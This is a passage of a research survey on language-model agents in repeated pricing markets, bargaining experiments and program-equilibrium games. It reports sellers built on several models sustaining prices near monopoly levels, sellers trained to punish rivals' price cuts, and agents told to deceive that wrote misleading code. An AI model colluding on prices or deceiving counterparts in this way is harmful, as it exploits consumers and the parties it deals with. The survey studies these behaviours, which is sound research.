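| **GPT only** | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 | – |
| **Gemini and Claude** | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 | Claude 0.95, Gemini 0.88 |
| **Gemini and DeepSeek** | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | DeepSeek 0.87, Gemini 0.59 |
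| **Claude and DeepSeek** | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 | DeepSeek 0.39, Claude 0.27 |
| **Gemini and GPT** | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 | Gemini 0.52, GPT 0.17 |
| **Claude and GPT** | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 | Claude 0.25, GPT −0.32 |
| **DeepSeek and GPT** | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 | DeepSeek 0.26, GPT −0.48 |
| **All four** | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 | Claude 0.16, DeepSeek 0.12, Gemini 0.09, GPT −0.29 |

Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, regardless of which other models were in the market. DeepSeek sellers opened at 2.74 on average and GPT sellers at 1.87, with wide variation. Since most opening prices were above the monopoly price, prices usually fell at first. During the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers answered about half of new undercuts with a cut of their own. After that they answered only about a fifth, so prices tended to stay at the level they had reached. Gemini sellers also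 ended with the highest prices and led the other sellers in their markets to charge more.

Gemini anchored the high price but gained less from it than its partners did. In the markets it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. This six-cent gap gave each DeepSeek seller an extra 28% of the possible monopoly gain in every round. Among the three models that colluded, DeepSeek earned the most in the two-model markets, followed by Claude and then Gemini. In the fully mixed market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, although Lee describes the order there as unchanged.

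Gemini led by opening with a high price and later leaving most undercuts unanswered, although it was not a leader in the strict sense because all the sellers moved simultaneously. The result still resembles theoretical models of price leadership, in which the follower gains more than the leader. DeepSeek exploited Gemini if the benchmark is an equal split of the profits, but Gemini still earned much more than it would have in the one-round Nash equilibrium.

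GPT sellers kept moving their prices slightly toward their rivals' latest prices, and two such sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling. In 14 of the 20 GPT-only runs, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, well above the monopoly price. In four of the Gemini-only runs, prices stayed at the opening level of 3.00, which left each seller with less than half the Nash profit, though the sellers described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

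The evidence for the models' earnings ranking is stronger than the evidence for an effect of mixing them. When Lee resampled the runs, all six gaps between paired models kept their direction in 99.95% of draws. But on Lee's main statistical test, none of the seven mixed markets differed reliably from the single-model markets after correction for multiple comparisons. These cheap models, run with minimal reasoning, may also have missed that a price of 3.00 was unprofitable.

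### Is anyone punishing the undercutter?

If sellers ignore most undercuts, it is unclear whether threats are holding prices up. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tests this by copying a running market and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one round. Both markets use the same random draws, so any later difference comes from the cut, apart from some noise in how the models run. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that fully matches the cut also charges 1.63 in the next round. A rival that only maximizes its current profit would lower its price by about 30–45% of the cut, so only a larger response can count as punishment.

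The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, as a seller in a two-seller market. They trained it against copies of itself, against a tit-for-tat seller that copied the model's last price, and against a cheater. The cheater undercut the monopoly price by 10–25% in about half the rounds, and only a costly price war would make it stop for a while. The table shows how the trained sellers later behaved against copies of themselves.

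| Trained against | Collusion index | Share of a 10% cut that the rival follows | Result for the seller that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copies of itself** | 0.10 | 0% | No clear gain or loss |
| **Tit for tat** | 0.96 | 0% | Gains |
| **The cheater** | 0.96 | 100% | Loses |

The last two pairs charge almost the same price and earn almost the same profit, but only the sellers trained against cheaters enforce that price by punishing cuts. The sellers trained against tit for tat learned to avoid being punished, but they didn't learn to punish. Tit for tat never cuts first, so they never had to respond to a price cut during training.

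Even the cheater-trained sellers enforced high prices only weakly. The table shows one training run, but only four of nine runs produced sellers that made a 10% price cut unprofitable. Cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them. The sellers never learned to start a price war, though one would have stopped the cheater and been profitable. A seller can match a cut by copying its rival's last price from the prompt, but a price war requires a number that isn't there. In each run, the model tried a price war at most 23 times in about 40,000 responses to cheating, too rarely to learn from it.

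When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one response out of ten, the model learned it in all four runs. In three of those runs, the model used the price war only in situations like those where it had been forced. Q-learning, which tries every price, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience. Tran and Yu trained small language models, so larger ones might discover more strategies on their own.

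The same paper also casts doubt on an earlier sign that sellers punish price cuts. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, sellers' prices tended to follow their rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in sellers whose objective covered only the current round, which have no reason to punish. In their rerun of the experiment, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort matched a 10% price cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, so punishment doesn't guarantee high prices. Other models wrote about price wars in their notes but never started one.

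### Showing agents more, or less

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) compares how agents behave when they see each other's individual actions with how they behave when they see only the total. The agents ran on Gemini Pro and played two games. One was a duopoly in which each agent chose a quantity and the price was 15 − q₁ − q₂. In this market, the Nash equilibrium is 5 units each, and the best joint outcome is 3.75 units each.

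In one two-agent session, both agents began with an output of 5. One cut its output to 4 in the second round, the other followed two rounds later, and both reached 3.75 by the fifth round. When the researchers forced one agent to produce 5.625, its best response to 3.75, the other raised its output to 5, then returned to 3.75 after the first made a large cut. Near the end, the agents went back to serving their own interests, and in the last round one played its exact best response.

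Larger groups also cooperated when each agent could see every other agent's output, but behaved erratically when the agents saw only the total. Yao and colleagues consider this difference irrational, because the price depends only on total output. They are right about an agent that wants to play its best response, but an agent that wants to reward cooperation has good reason to care who produced what, since the total doesn't show which agent cheated.

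The agents that saw only totals also didn't know how many opponents they had, so the comparison changed two things at once, and the paper gives no figures for the erratic play. Prompts also affected behavior. Agents told to maximize profit in the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium. In the other game, agents bid for shares of a resource. They were told that everyone would gain from lower bids and advised to match low bids and punish high ones, so their cooperation was partly a result of following instructions.

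Tran and Yu also tested visibility in a simulated trading market. They told Qwen3-8B agents to punish a rival that traded too aggressively. When the agents could see each other's orders, they responded clearly to a forced deviation. When they could see only the total flow of orders, which included random trades, their response was too small to distinguish from zero, and the deviation was profitable. Tran and Yu attribute this result to false alarms, which also cause needless price wars in Green and Porter's theory.

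Both comparisons suggest that cooperation and punishment work better when agents can see who did what. The agents moved simultaneously in all of the repeated games and markets above, so the results can't show whether a language model that sees a rival's current price would undercut it slightly, as a follower in price theory does.

Visible information does not always lead to better choices. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* studies how Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B turn what they observe into actions. In its simplest game, the model repeatedly faces an opponent that picks each of two actions with a fixed probability. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model that estimates this probability from the language model's internal activity. They also asked the language model for its own estimate.

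The probe's estimates were closer to the truth than the estimates the model stated. A player that chose its best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the language model did in about 95% of games. Llama's choices were only about a third of the way from random play to the best possible play. Much of the loss therefore occurred after the model had extracted the useful information. GPT-4 had a similar problem in Battle of the Sexes, where it predicted that its partner would alternate but didn't act on the prediction.

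Writing the probe's estimate into the prompt changed the models' choices but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. In another test, the prompt described zero, two or four strategies that the opponent might be using. The larger models chose the best response most often when the prompt described none and least often when it described four. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this is only suggestive evidence that extra information hurts.

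The models had difficulty using a long record. The probe could recover the opponent's first and latest actions from Llama's internal activity more easily than those in between. As rounds passed, the models also adjusted their estimates less than the evidence justified. An opponent could exploit this by cooperating early, cheating in the middle and cooperating again near the end. But the prompt in these games asked for only a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning. Models that can reason first may use the record better.

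### How much depends on the wording

An agent sees the past only as text in its prompt, so researchers must decide how to write that text. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how much such decisions matter in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from the table at the start of this report. They ran each version 30 times with four models.

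The description of the agent's character had the largest effect. Each version described a strategic agent that wanted to maximize its payoff, but the format differed. Pairs of GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time when the description was a plain paragraph and 23% when it was a bulleted list. The largest difference between formats was 78 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 8 for DeepSeek.

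The format of the memory mattered less. The researchers presented past rounds as a table or a story, with or without summary statistics. The choice of format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by at most 6 points and had no statistically significant effect on the other three models. Gemini's estimated change was 14 points, however, so 30 runs may have been too few to detect a real effect.

A difference in wording can have a larger effect when agents play each other than when they play fixed programs. Changing the description from a paragraph to a list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against fixed programs and by 75 points when two copies played each other. Each agent's choices become part of the other's history, so one early defection can lead to more. The effect was also larger between copies of the Claude and Gemini models, but smaller between copies of DeepSeek.

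Language models can also react to the scale of payoffs or prices when it has no strategic meaning. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* multiplied every payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1 or by 10, which leaves every best response the same, and found that cooperation still depended on the size of the payoffs. When Tran and Yu multiplied the currency unit by ten, six of the seven price levels they compared moved relative to the Nash and monopoly prices.

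Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in an earlier version of their audit, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, that researchers should make no claim stronger than their robustness checks support. By that standard, a cooperation rate from a single prompt is weak evidence of how a model behaves in general, and comparing rates from papers that used different prompts is risky. Comparisons that change one feature and keep the rest of the prompt fixed are more trustworthy, especially if several models respond in the same direction. Chupilkin's result on known endings meets that test better than Yao and colleagues' result on visibility, which has detailed evidence from only one model.

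## Turn order, first offers and private information in negotiations between language-model agents

Two agents that negotiate a deal get nothing until both agree, so the value of an offer depends on what an agent would lose by refusing it. Rubinstein (1982) analyzed the standard case, in which a buyer and a seller divide a gain of 1, the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would accept. They take turns making offers until one accepts, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal by d for both.

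Let x be the share that an agent can expect to keep when it makes an offer. If the other agent refuses, it makes the next offer and keeps x then, which is worth dx now. It will therefore accept dx but nothing less. The proposer keeps the rest, so x = 1 − dx, which gives

x = 1 / (1 + d)

If d is the fraction of a deal's value that remains after a one-round delay, the first proposer gets 0.67 of the total when d is 0.5 and 0.53 when d is 0.9. The advantage shrinks as rounds get shorter, because less value is lost when an offer is refused. If a deal loses 10% of its value each day and the agents exchange one offer a day, d is 0.9. If they exchange one every hour, d is about 0.996 and the first proposer gets 0.501. Agents that exchange offers within seconds should gain almost nothing from going first, unless the rules make the deal lose substantial value each round.

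Differences in patience matter much more than who makes the first offer. If the first proposer discounts by d₁ and the other agent by d₂, the first proposer gets a share of (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂) of the gain. An agent that discounts by 0.9 and faces one that discounts by 0.4 gets 94% of the gain if it opens and 84% if it doesn't.

Rubinstein's model has no deadline. With a deadline, the agent that makes the final offer can demand nearly everything, and that advantage can outweigh the advantage of making the first offer. If d is 0.9 and the talks end after ten offers, the first proposer gets only 34%, because the other agent makes the tenth offer.

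An opening offer can also help the side that makes it through anchoring, the tendency of the first number named to pull later numbers toward it. Anchoring can happen even if neither side loses anything by waiting. To tell the two effects apart, an experimenter has to vary who opens and the opening number independently.

### When only the buyer knows demand

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in a supply-chain negotiation. The seller makes goods for 30 per unit, and the buyer resells them for 60. Demand averages either 80 or 40 units. The buyer knows which, while the seller considers both equally likely. They take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and the prompts give both agents' discount factors.

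In theory, a buyer that makes the first offer reveals its demand through the quantity it asks for, and the seller accepts at once. A seller that makes the first offer should propose a contract that only a high-demand buyer would accept. A low-demand buyer should reject it and make a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. Agreement should therefore take 1.25 rounds on average, but it took an average of 2.98 rounds in 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model.

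Buyers that made the first offer came close to what theory predicts, asking for 77.8 units on average when demand was high and 41.6 when it was low. Sellers that made the first offer proposed 60.5 units on average, roughly halfway between the two demand levels. This suits neither kind of buyer, a mistake that helps explain the extra rounds.

The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible joint profit before discounting. After discounting, they kept only 66.2%, compared with 96.4% in theory. This loss depends on the discount factors in the prompts, since a real round takes seconds. The models responded to these factors, and the average negotiation lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02 when Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompts.

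Buyers got 54.1% of the profit when they proposed first and 52.8% when they proposed second, so who opened made little difference. For the four pairs of discount factors in the experiment, Rubinstein's formula predicts an average advantage of about 8 percentage points from opening. But under the ten-round limit, opening is a disadvantage of about 4 points for agents that reason back from the last offer. The small difference is therefore weak evidence that the models misjudged the value of opening.

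Patience had a much larger effect. When the buyer's discount factor was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, buyers got 71% of the profit, compared with about 91% in theory. With the discount factors reversed, they got 40%, compared with about 13% in theory. Buyers' shares moved in the direction the theory predicts but stayed closer to an equal split. The experimental design explained only 15% of the variation in buyers' shares, and patience accounted for 90% of that explained variation.

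That calculation left out the model's developer, which also mattered. Buyers negotiating against copies of themselves averaged 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. These figures can mislead because they depend on both the buyer's strength and the seller's weakness. Buyers running Qwen3-Max, the strongest Qwen model in the study, got 91% against copies of themselves but only about 60% against GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro sellers.

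An owner can choose how patient its agent is. When the owner's true discount factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if their prompt gave it as 0.9. Delegating to an agent more patient than its owner is a kind of commitment, because the agent will hold out where the owner would give in. The results for buyers were less consistent. When the owner's true factor was 0.9, five of the nine models did better as buyers with a less patient prompt, the opposite of what Rubinstein's formula implies.

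This commitment was also unusually easy to observe. Both discount factors were in each agent's prompt, and the agents had no reason to doubt them. A real counterpart would see only the offers, and Liang and Xu didn't test whether chosen patience is still an advantage in that case.

### Does it pay to open?

Three other experiments had different results. Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs at the Bargaining Table*, had two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra bargain over a single item. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, used their new benchmark, AgoraBench, to test three older Gemini models as buyers of a camera. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people divide 100 points with each other or with GPT-5.4.

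| Experiment | Who opened | Cost of delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Liang and Xu** | Buyer or seller | Discount factors in the prompt | Almost no effect on buyers' shares |
| **Deng and colleagues** | Always the seller | Only implied, by telling agents to be patient or quick | Informed sellers got 63% if both sides were patient and 78% if both were in a hurry |
| **Oh and colleagues** | Buyer or seller | None | Two buyers paid less when they opened, and one paid more |
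| **Fu and colleagues** | Always the more patient player | Discount factors in the rules | Opening offers left the first mover about 60 points |

Sellers got a larger share when both sides were in a hurry, which fits Rubinstein's model, where making the first offer is a bigger advantage when the players are less patient. Deng and colleagues used the prices to infer discount factors of 0.59 for patient agents and 0.28 for hurried ones. But the seller always made the first offer, so the advantage could have come from being the seller rather than from moving first.

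The study found no strong first-mover advantage when patient agents didn't know each other's limits. Prices differed from the midpoint by about 9% of the total gain, compared with 13% when both were patient and informed. Haste therefore seems to have mattered more than information about limits. But a one-sided information advantage had a large effect. When both agents were in a hurry and only the buyer knew the other side's limit, the average price was about halfway between the two limits.

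AgoraBench doesn't penalize delay, so any gain from making the first offer must come from the amounts offered. As the buyer, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $423 on average when it made the first offer, compared with $432 when the seller opened at $520. When the buyer opened, the price fell from $455 to $435 for Gemini 1.0 Pro but rose from $476 to $486 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Oh and colleagues interpret the results as a possible first-mover advantage for buyers. The evidence is weak because only two of the three models, all of them old, paid less when they opened, and a buyer that opens too high can pay more than necessary.

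In the game with people, the first mover has a higher discount factor than the other player (0.6 against 0.4) and makes both the first and last of the three offers, so the experiment can't isolate the benefit of making the first offer. If both players care only about points, the first mover should offer 16 and keep 84. If the discount factors were swapped, the first mover could still keep 64.

Actual offers were much more equal. The same players offered an average of 42 points to other people and 38 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of exactly 40 in 253 of 260 games. Fu and colleagues report a stronger first-mover advantage in games against the AI. Weaker concern for fairness may explain part of that difference, since players also offered the AI less.

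In the market models of price competition, a firm usually gains more by following than by leading. In these bargaining experiments, the only possible sign of a similar benefit from waiting is the one Gemini buyer that paid more when it made the first offer.

### The pull of the first number

The best evidence of anchoring comes from experiments that change the opening number and keep the item the same. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran negotiations over 161 items from classified advertisements. In one condition, they prompted sellers to open above their target price but didn't specify a figure.

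Instructing the seller to open above its target price raised the final price with all four models tested, by an average of 26–44% of the gap between the buyer's target and the seller's. In one example, the seller of an apartment wanted $2,550 and the buyer wanted to pay $1,530. They settled at $2,150 when the seller opened at $2,550, and at $2,450 when it opened at $2,750. The instruction may also have made sellers bargain harder later on, so the higher opening offer might not explain the whole increase.

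Warning the buyer about the tactic of opening high removed between a sixth and a half of the price increase. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better. With a warning, a buyer running one such model, QwQ, lost nothing on average to the high opening, while one running OpenAI's o1 still lost about half as much as without one.

In 32 of the 50 negotiations that Takenami and colleagues examined closely, GPT-4o buyers also reported more satisfaction when the seller opened with a high price than when it did not, even though prices were higher. The researchers suggest that the buyers counted the seller's lowering of its first price as a success.

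In AgoraBench, increasing the seller's opening price from $520 to $550 raised the average final price by $5 to $15, depending on the buyer's model. A buyer can have good reason to respond to a high opening price, since it may indicate that the seller's costs are high. These experiments don't distinguish that inference from a bias.

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, looked for anchoring in newer models. The seller always made the first offer, and the researchers rescaled each price so that 0 was the seller's limit and 1 was the buyer's. On this scale, opening and final prices had a correlation of 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

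Those correlations probably overstate the effect. Suppose a seller always opens at 50 and settles at 45, whatever the two limits are. The rescaled opening and final prices would still be correlated, because both depend on the same limits. Ríos and colleagues found that opening prices clustered at round numbers such as 50, so the concern is realistic. Their result is compatible with strong anchoring in recent models but doesn't establish it.

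Some models also go back on their own offers. In an AgoraBench negotiation, a GPT-4o mini buyer offered $480, went down to $475 and $450, then returned to $480 and closed the deal. People seldom take back concessions like this. A seller facing such a buyer can't assume that the next offer will be at least as high as the last.

### When speed decides who proposes first

If several sellers answer the same request, the fastest makes the first proposal. The advantage of going first depends on how readily the buyer accepts the first proposal.

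GPT-5.4 accepted 84% of people's opening offers in Fu and colleagues' experiment. Accepting was sensible, because refusing was worth at most 16 points in theory and nearly every offer was higher, so by that standard GPT-5.4 refused too often. The supply-chain negotiations lasted about three rounds on average, so accepting the first offer can't have been the norm there.

A seller that holds out longer can also keep more of the profit. When GPT-5.2 sold to the smaller GPT-5 mini, they settled after an average of 2.46 rounds and the buyer got 35% of the profit. With the roles reversed, they settled after an average of 2.03 rounds and the buyer got 52%.

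A buyer can lose more by accepting quickly when it has several potential sellers than when it has only one. Suppose each seller's price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10 and $20. A buyer that takes the first offer pays $15 on average, while one that waits for five offers and takes the cheapest pays $11.67. If buyers accept the first offer within their budget, sellers gain more by answering faster than by charging less.

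The experiments with GPT-5.4 and the supply chain involved only two parties at a time, so they can't show how often a model would take the first of several competing offers. To test this directly, researchers could present the same offers in different orders and count how often the model accepts the first one.

### People and models compared

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and four small OpenAI models negotiated the price of a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The median price was $230,000 when people negotiated with each other. It was $225,000 to $228,500 when copies of the same model did, whether the agents could write freely or exchange only numbers.

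Some of the model sellers disclosed their minimum price early, against their instructions. This revealed their private information and might explain why two of the models usually settled at exactly that minimum. But the bias toward buyers varied. When the prompts described each side's alternatives and time pressure, GPT-4.1 nano often settled at $235,000, even in a scenario where the buyer had the stronger position.

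Groups can also reach similar results through different behavior. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which groups of three traded colored chips that each player valued differently. In the medium-difficulty version, groups of GPT-4o agents captured 62% of the possible gains and groups of people captured 59%. The models made cautious, generous proposals that other models usually accepted, while people made proposals that looked fairer but were refused more often.

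A program designed for the game did best. It captured up to 80% of the gains by making self-interested proposals, which the other players often refused. A high acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of bargaining skill.

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tradeoff in a competition with about 120,000 negotiations. The 253 entrants wrote prompts for agents that all ran on GPT-4o mini. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals but claimed less value in the deals they made.

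### Worse deals that nobody noticed

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees in December 2025. The items included a snowboard, a folding bike and a bag of ping-pong balls. Each employee had a $100 budget and explained in an interview beforehand what they wanted. The agents then bargained without consulting the employees and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

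Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once but carried out the trades from only one. In two versions, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The system chose at random which agent could act next, so a faster agent had no advantage.

For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are substantial differences given the average price of about $20. The same broken bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Opus agents also completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents.

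Participants didn't seem to notice the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance.

The stronger agents exploited the people Haiku represented, if the benchmark is the deal those people would have got with Opus. They could see their own prices but had no clear view of what a better agent would have achieved. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of people who gave that instruction.

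The participants were colleagues who volunteered, and the sums were small. A company that buys thousands of items could compare agents statistically and might find a disadvantage that individual sellers would miss.

### What changes when the same agents meet again

Almost all of this evidence comes from single negotiations. Fu and colleagues formed new pairs at random in every round and gave GPT-5.4 no memory of earlier rounds. Vaccaro and colleagues modeled their competition on Robert Axelrod's tournaments for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two programs met for many rounds in a row, but each negotiation in their competition stood alone.

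The chip-trading game is closer to a continuing relationship, since the same three players made nine proposals and could see the full history. But the players knew when it would end and had little time to build a reputation or retaliate.

Testing agents in a single negotiation may understate the value of toughness. An agent that refuses a slightly unfair offer loses money if the talks fail, but if it will meet the same partner again, the refusal can build a reputation that brings better offers later.

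Agents also have more to gain from hiding private information when they will meet again. A buyer that opens by asking for 78 units reveals that its demand is high, which matters little if it never meets the seller again. If its demand stays high and the same seller returns next month, a patient buyer has reason to understate its demand at first, like the high-value buyers in Albert and colleagues' pricing example. In Liang and Xu's experiment, high-demand buyers only occasionally posed as low-demand ones, but they could benefit from doing so in only one deal.

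Another problem with predictable agents is that a partner can learn their habits, perhaps before ever negotiating with them. To check how stable GPT-5.4's behavior was, Fu and colleagues gave the model every possible opening offer from 0 to 100 points, 100 times each, and recorded its replies. A rival that knew which model an agent ran on, and could guess its prompt, could run the same test in private. It would then enter the first negotiation with a good estimate of the lowest offer the agent would accept.

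## Agents that can read each other's strategies or sign enforceable contracts

If two agents can read each other's whole strategies before acting, neither has to infer the other's strategy from a sample of replies, as a rival testing a model in private does. Game theorists model this by having each player submit a computer program that receives the other player's source code and then chooses an action. Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could earn more by changing only their own program.

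In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, players A and B each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. Suppose B submits a program that cooperates if A's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If A submits the same program, both cooperate and earn 3. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A earns at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even if the players never meet again, although two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

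As with any reaction rule, this works only if the programs are visible and binding. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) describes how a secure area of a processor can partly guard against a player swapping its program after the other has read it. Outsiders can verify which code is running inside the secure area, but researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware.

The exact-copy program is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect. Two companies that wrote the same rule in slightly different code would defect against each other.

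### Programs that prove or simulate what the other will do

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If its system of logic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

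When two FairBots meet, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which seems circular. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, resolves this. For any statement X, if a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X.

1. Let X be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If X is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and X will be true.
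3. The logical system can prove step 2 by examining the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, X is provable. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The two programs can be written in different programming languages, since only their behavior matters. FairBot's main weakness is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 3 when it could earn 5. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this weakness by also requiring proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

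Real programs can't search for proofs forever. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, used computer-checked proofs to confirm that a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. They also settled how it plays against a program that cooperates unless it can prove the opponent will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other and every proof into an equally long one, so the two must choose opposite actions. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so FairBot defects and the other program cooperates.

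A program could instead simulate its opponent by running its code, but two programs that simulate each other would never finish. Oesterheld (2019) solved this by having the program cooperate immediately with a small probability, say 10%, and otherwise simulate the opponent and copy its action. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations stops after about ten steps on average. The last program cooperates and all the others copy it. An opponent that always defects earns 1.4 on average, compared with 3 for cooperating. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that proof-based and simulation-based programs can also cooperate with each other.

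### Credible promises make credible threats

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (Kalai et al., 2010) shows that when two players can make conditional commitments, they can reach any feasible pair of payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. The folk theorem for repeated games gives a similar range, but with conditional commitments a single encounter is enough.

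That range includes very unequal outcomes. Suppose A's program defects half the time and cooperates otherwise if B's program always cooperates with it, and always defects if B's program does anything else. B then earns 1.5 by always cooperating and at most 1 otherwise, so it cooperates and A averages 4. A exploits B relative to steady mutual cooperation, and this works because B can read A's threat and knows that it is binding.

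In Chicken, two programs that never yield leave both players with nothing. A commitment race carries the same danger. An agreement to toss a coin to decide who yields might prevent the clash, but a player who expects the other to yield would refuse it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, identify this as the limit of folk theorems. Players can reach any efficient outcome, but they may have to agree on what would happen without a deal in order to choose one.

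A safe Pareto improvement avoids that question because it is an agreement that makes nobody worse off, and at least one player better off in some cases, however they would have played the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate it with a version of Chicken in which B can also concede, which gives A a payoff of 8 and B a payoff of 0. B would never choose to concede, because yielding always gives it a higher payoff.

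| What they choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement | How they get them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both yield** | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | B concedes and A pays B 4 |
| **Only A insists** | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | B concedes and A pays B 3 |
| **Only B insists** | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | B concedes and A pays B 5 |
| **Both insist** | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | A lottery gives each −9 with probability 5/12 and 3 otherwise |

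The players still choose whether to insist or yield, but their choices now only determine which row of the agreement applies. The agreement moves every payoff halfway toward 5, which halves the differences between payoffs and gives neither player a new reason to insist. If the agreement removed the clash, insisting would become safer and the players might do it more often.

Payments between the players aren't enough in the ordinary game of Chicken, where each player earns 3 if both yield and 0 if both insist. If only one insists, that player earns 4 and the other earns 1. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outside buyer. Each player states a choice, but they agree that both will actually yield, which earns them 6 in total. Each player then keeps what the stated choices would have earned them, and the buyer gets the rest. If each states "insist" half the time, the buyer receives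 2 on average and should be willing to pay up to 2 in advance. Splitting a price of 2 raises each player's average from 2 to 3. The buyer must have no influence on the game, and the price must stay secret until the players have chosen.

Programs can contain such agreements. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that first compute what their default strategies would do and, if those would clash, switch to an outcome that is better for both.

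This only partly solves the problem of threats. In the table, a player who insists still gets the larger share against one who yields. The players may also have to agree on one of several possible improvements. In tests on random games, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made improvements available more often but tended to make bargaining over them harder.

### Language models that write programs for each other

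*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that no general method can verify what every possible program will do, and suggests using language models to interpret programs approximately.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models read strategies by asking them whether each of 239 human-written programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code. The question is fairly easy because it concerns only one very simple partner.

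Agents running on the model Kimi K2 then wrote programs to play a game against each other. In each of ten stages, an agent wrote one program, which played ten rounds and could read its opponent's code while playing. Before writing its next program, the agent saw its opponent's previous one. Some agents had instructions only to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped.

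All three types of agent generally did best against cooperative agents. The other two types exploited them moderately. The deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents. In GPT-4o's classification of the programs, only the deceptive agents often wrote code that seemed designed to mislead.

The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and many were variants of tit for tat. Tit for tat can sustain cooperation over ten rounds without reading any code, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of visible strategies.

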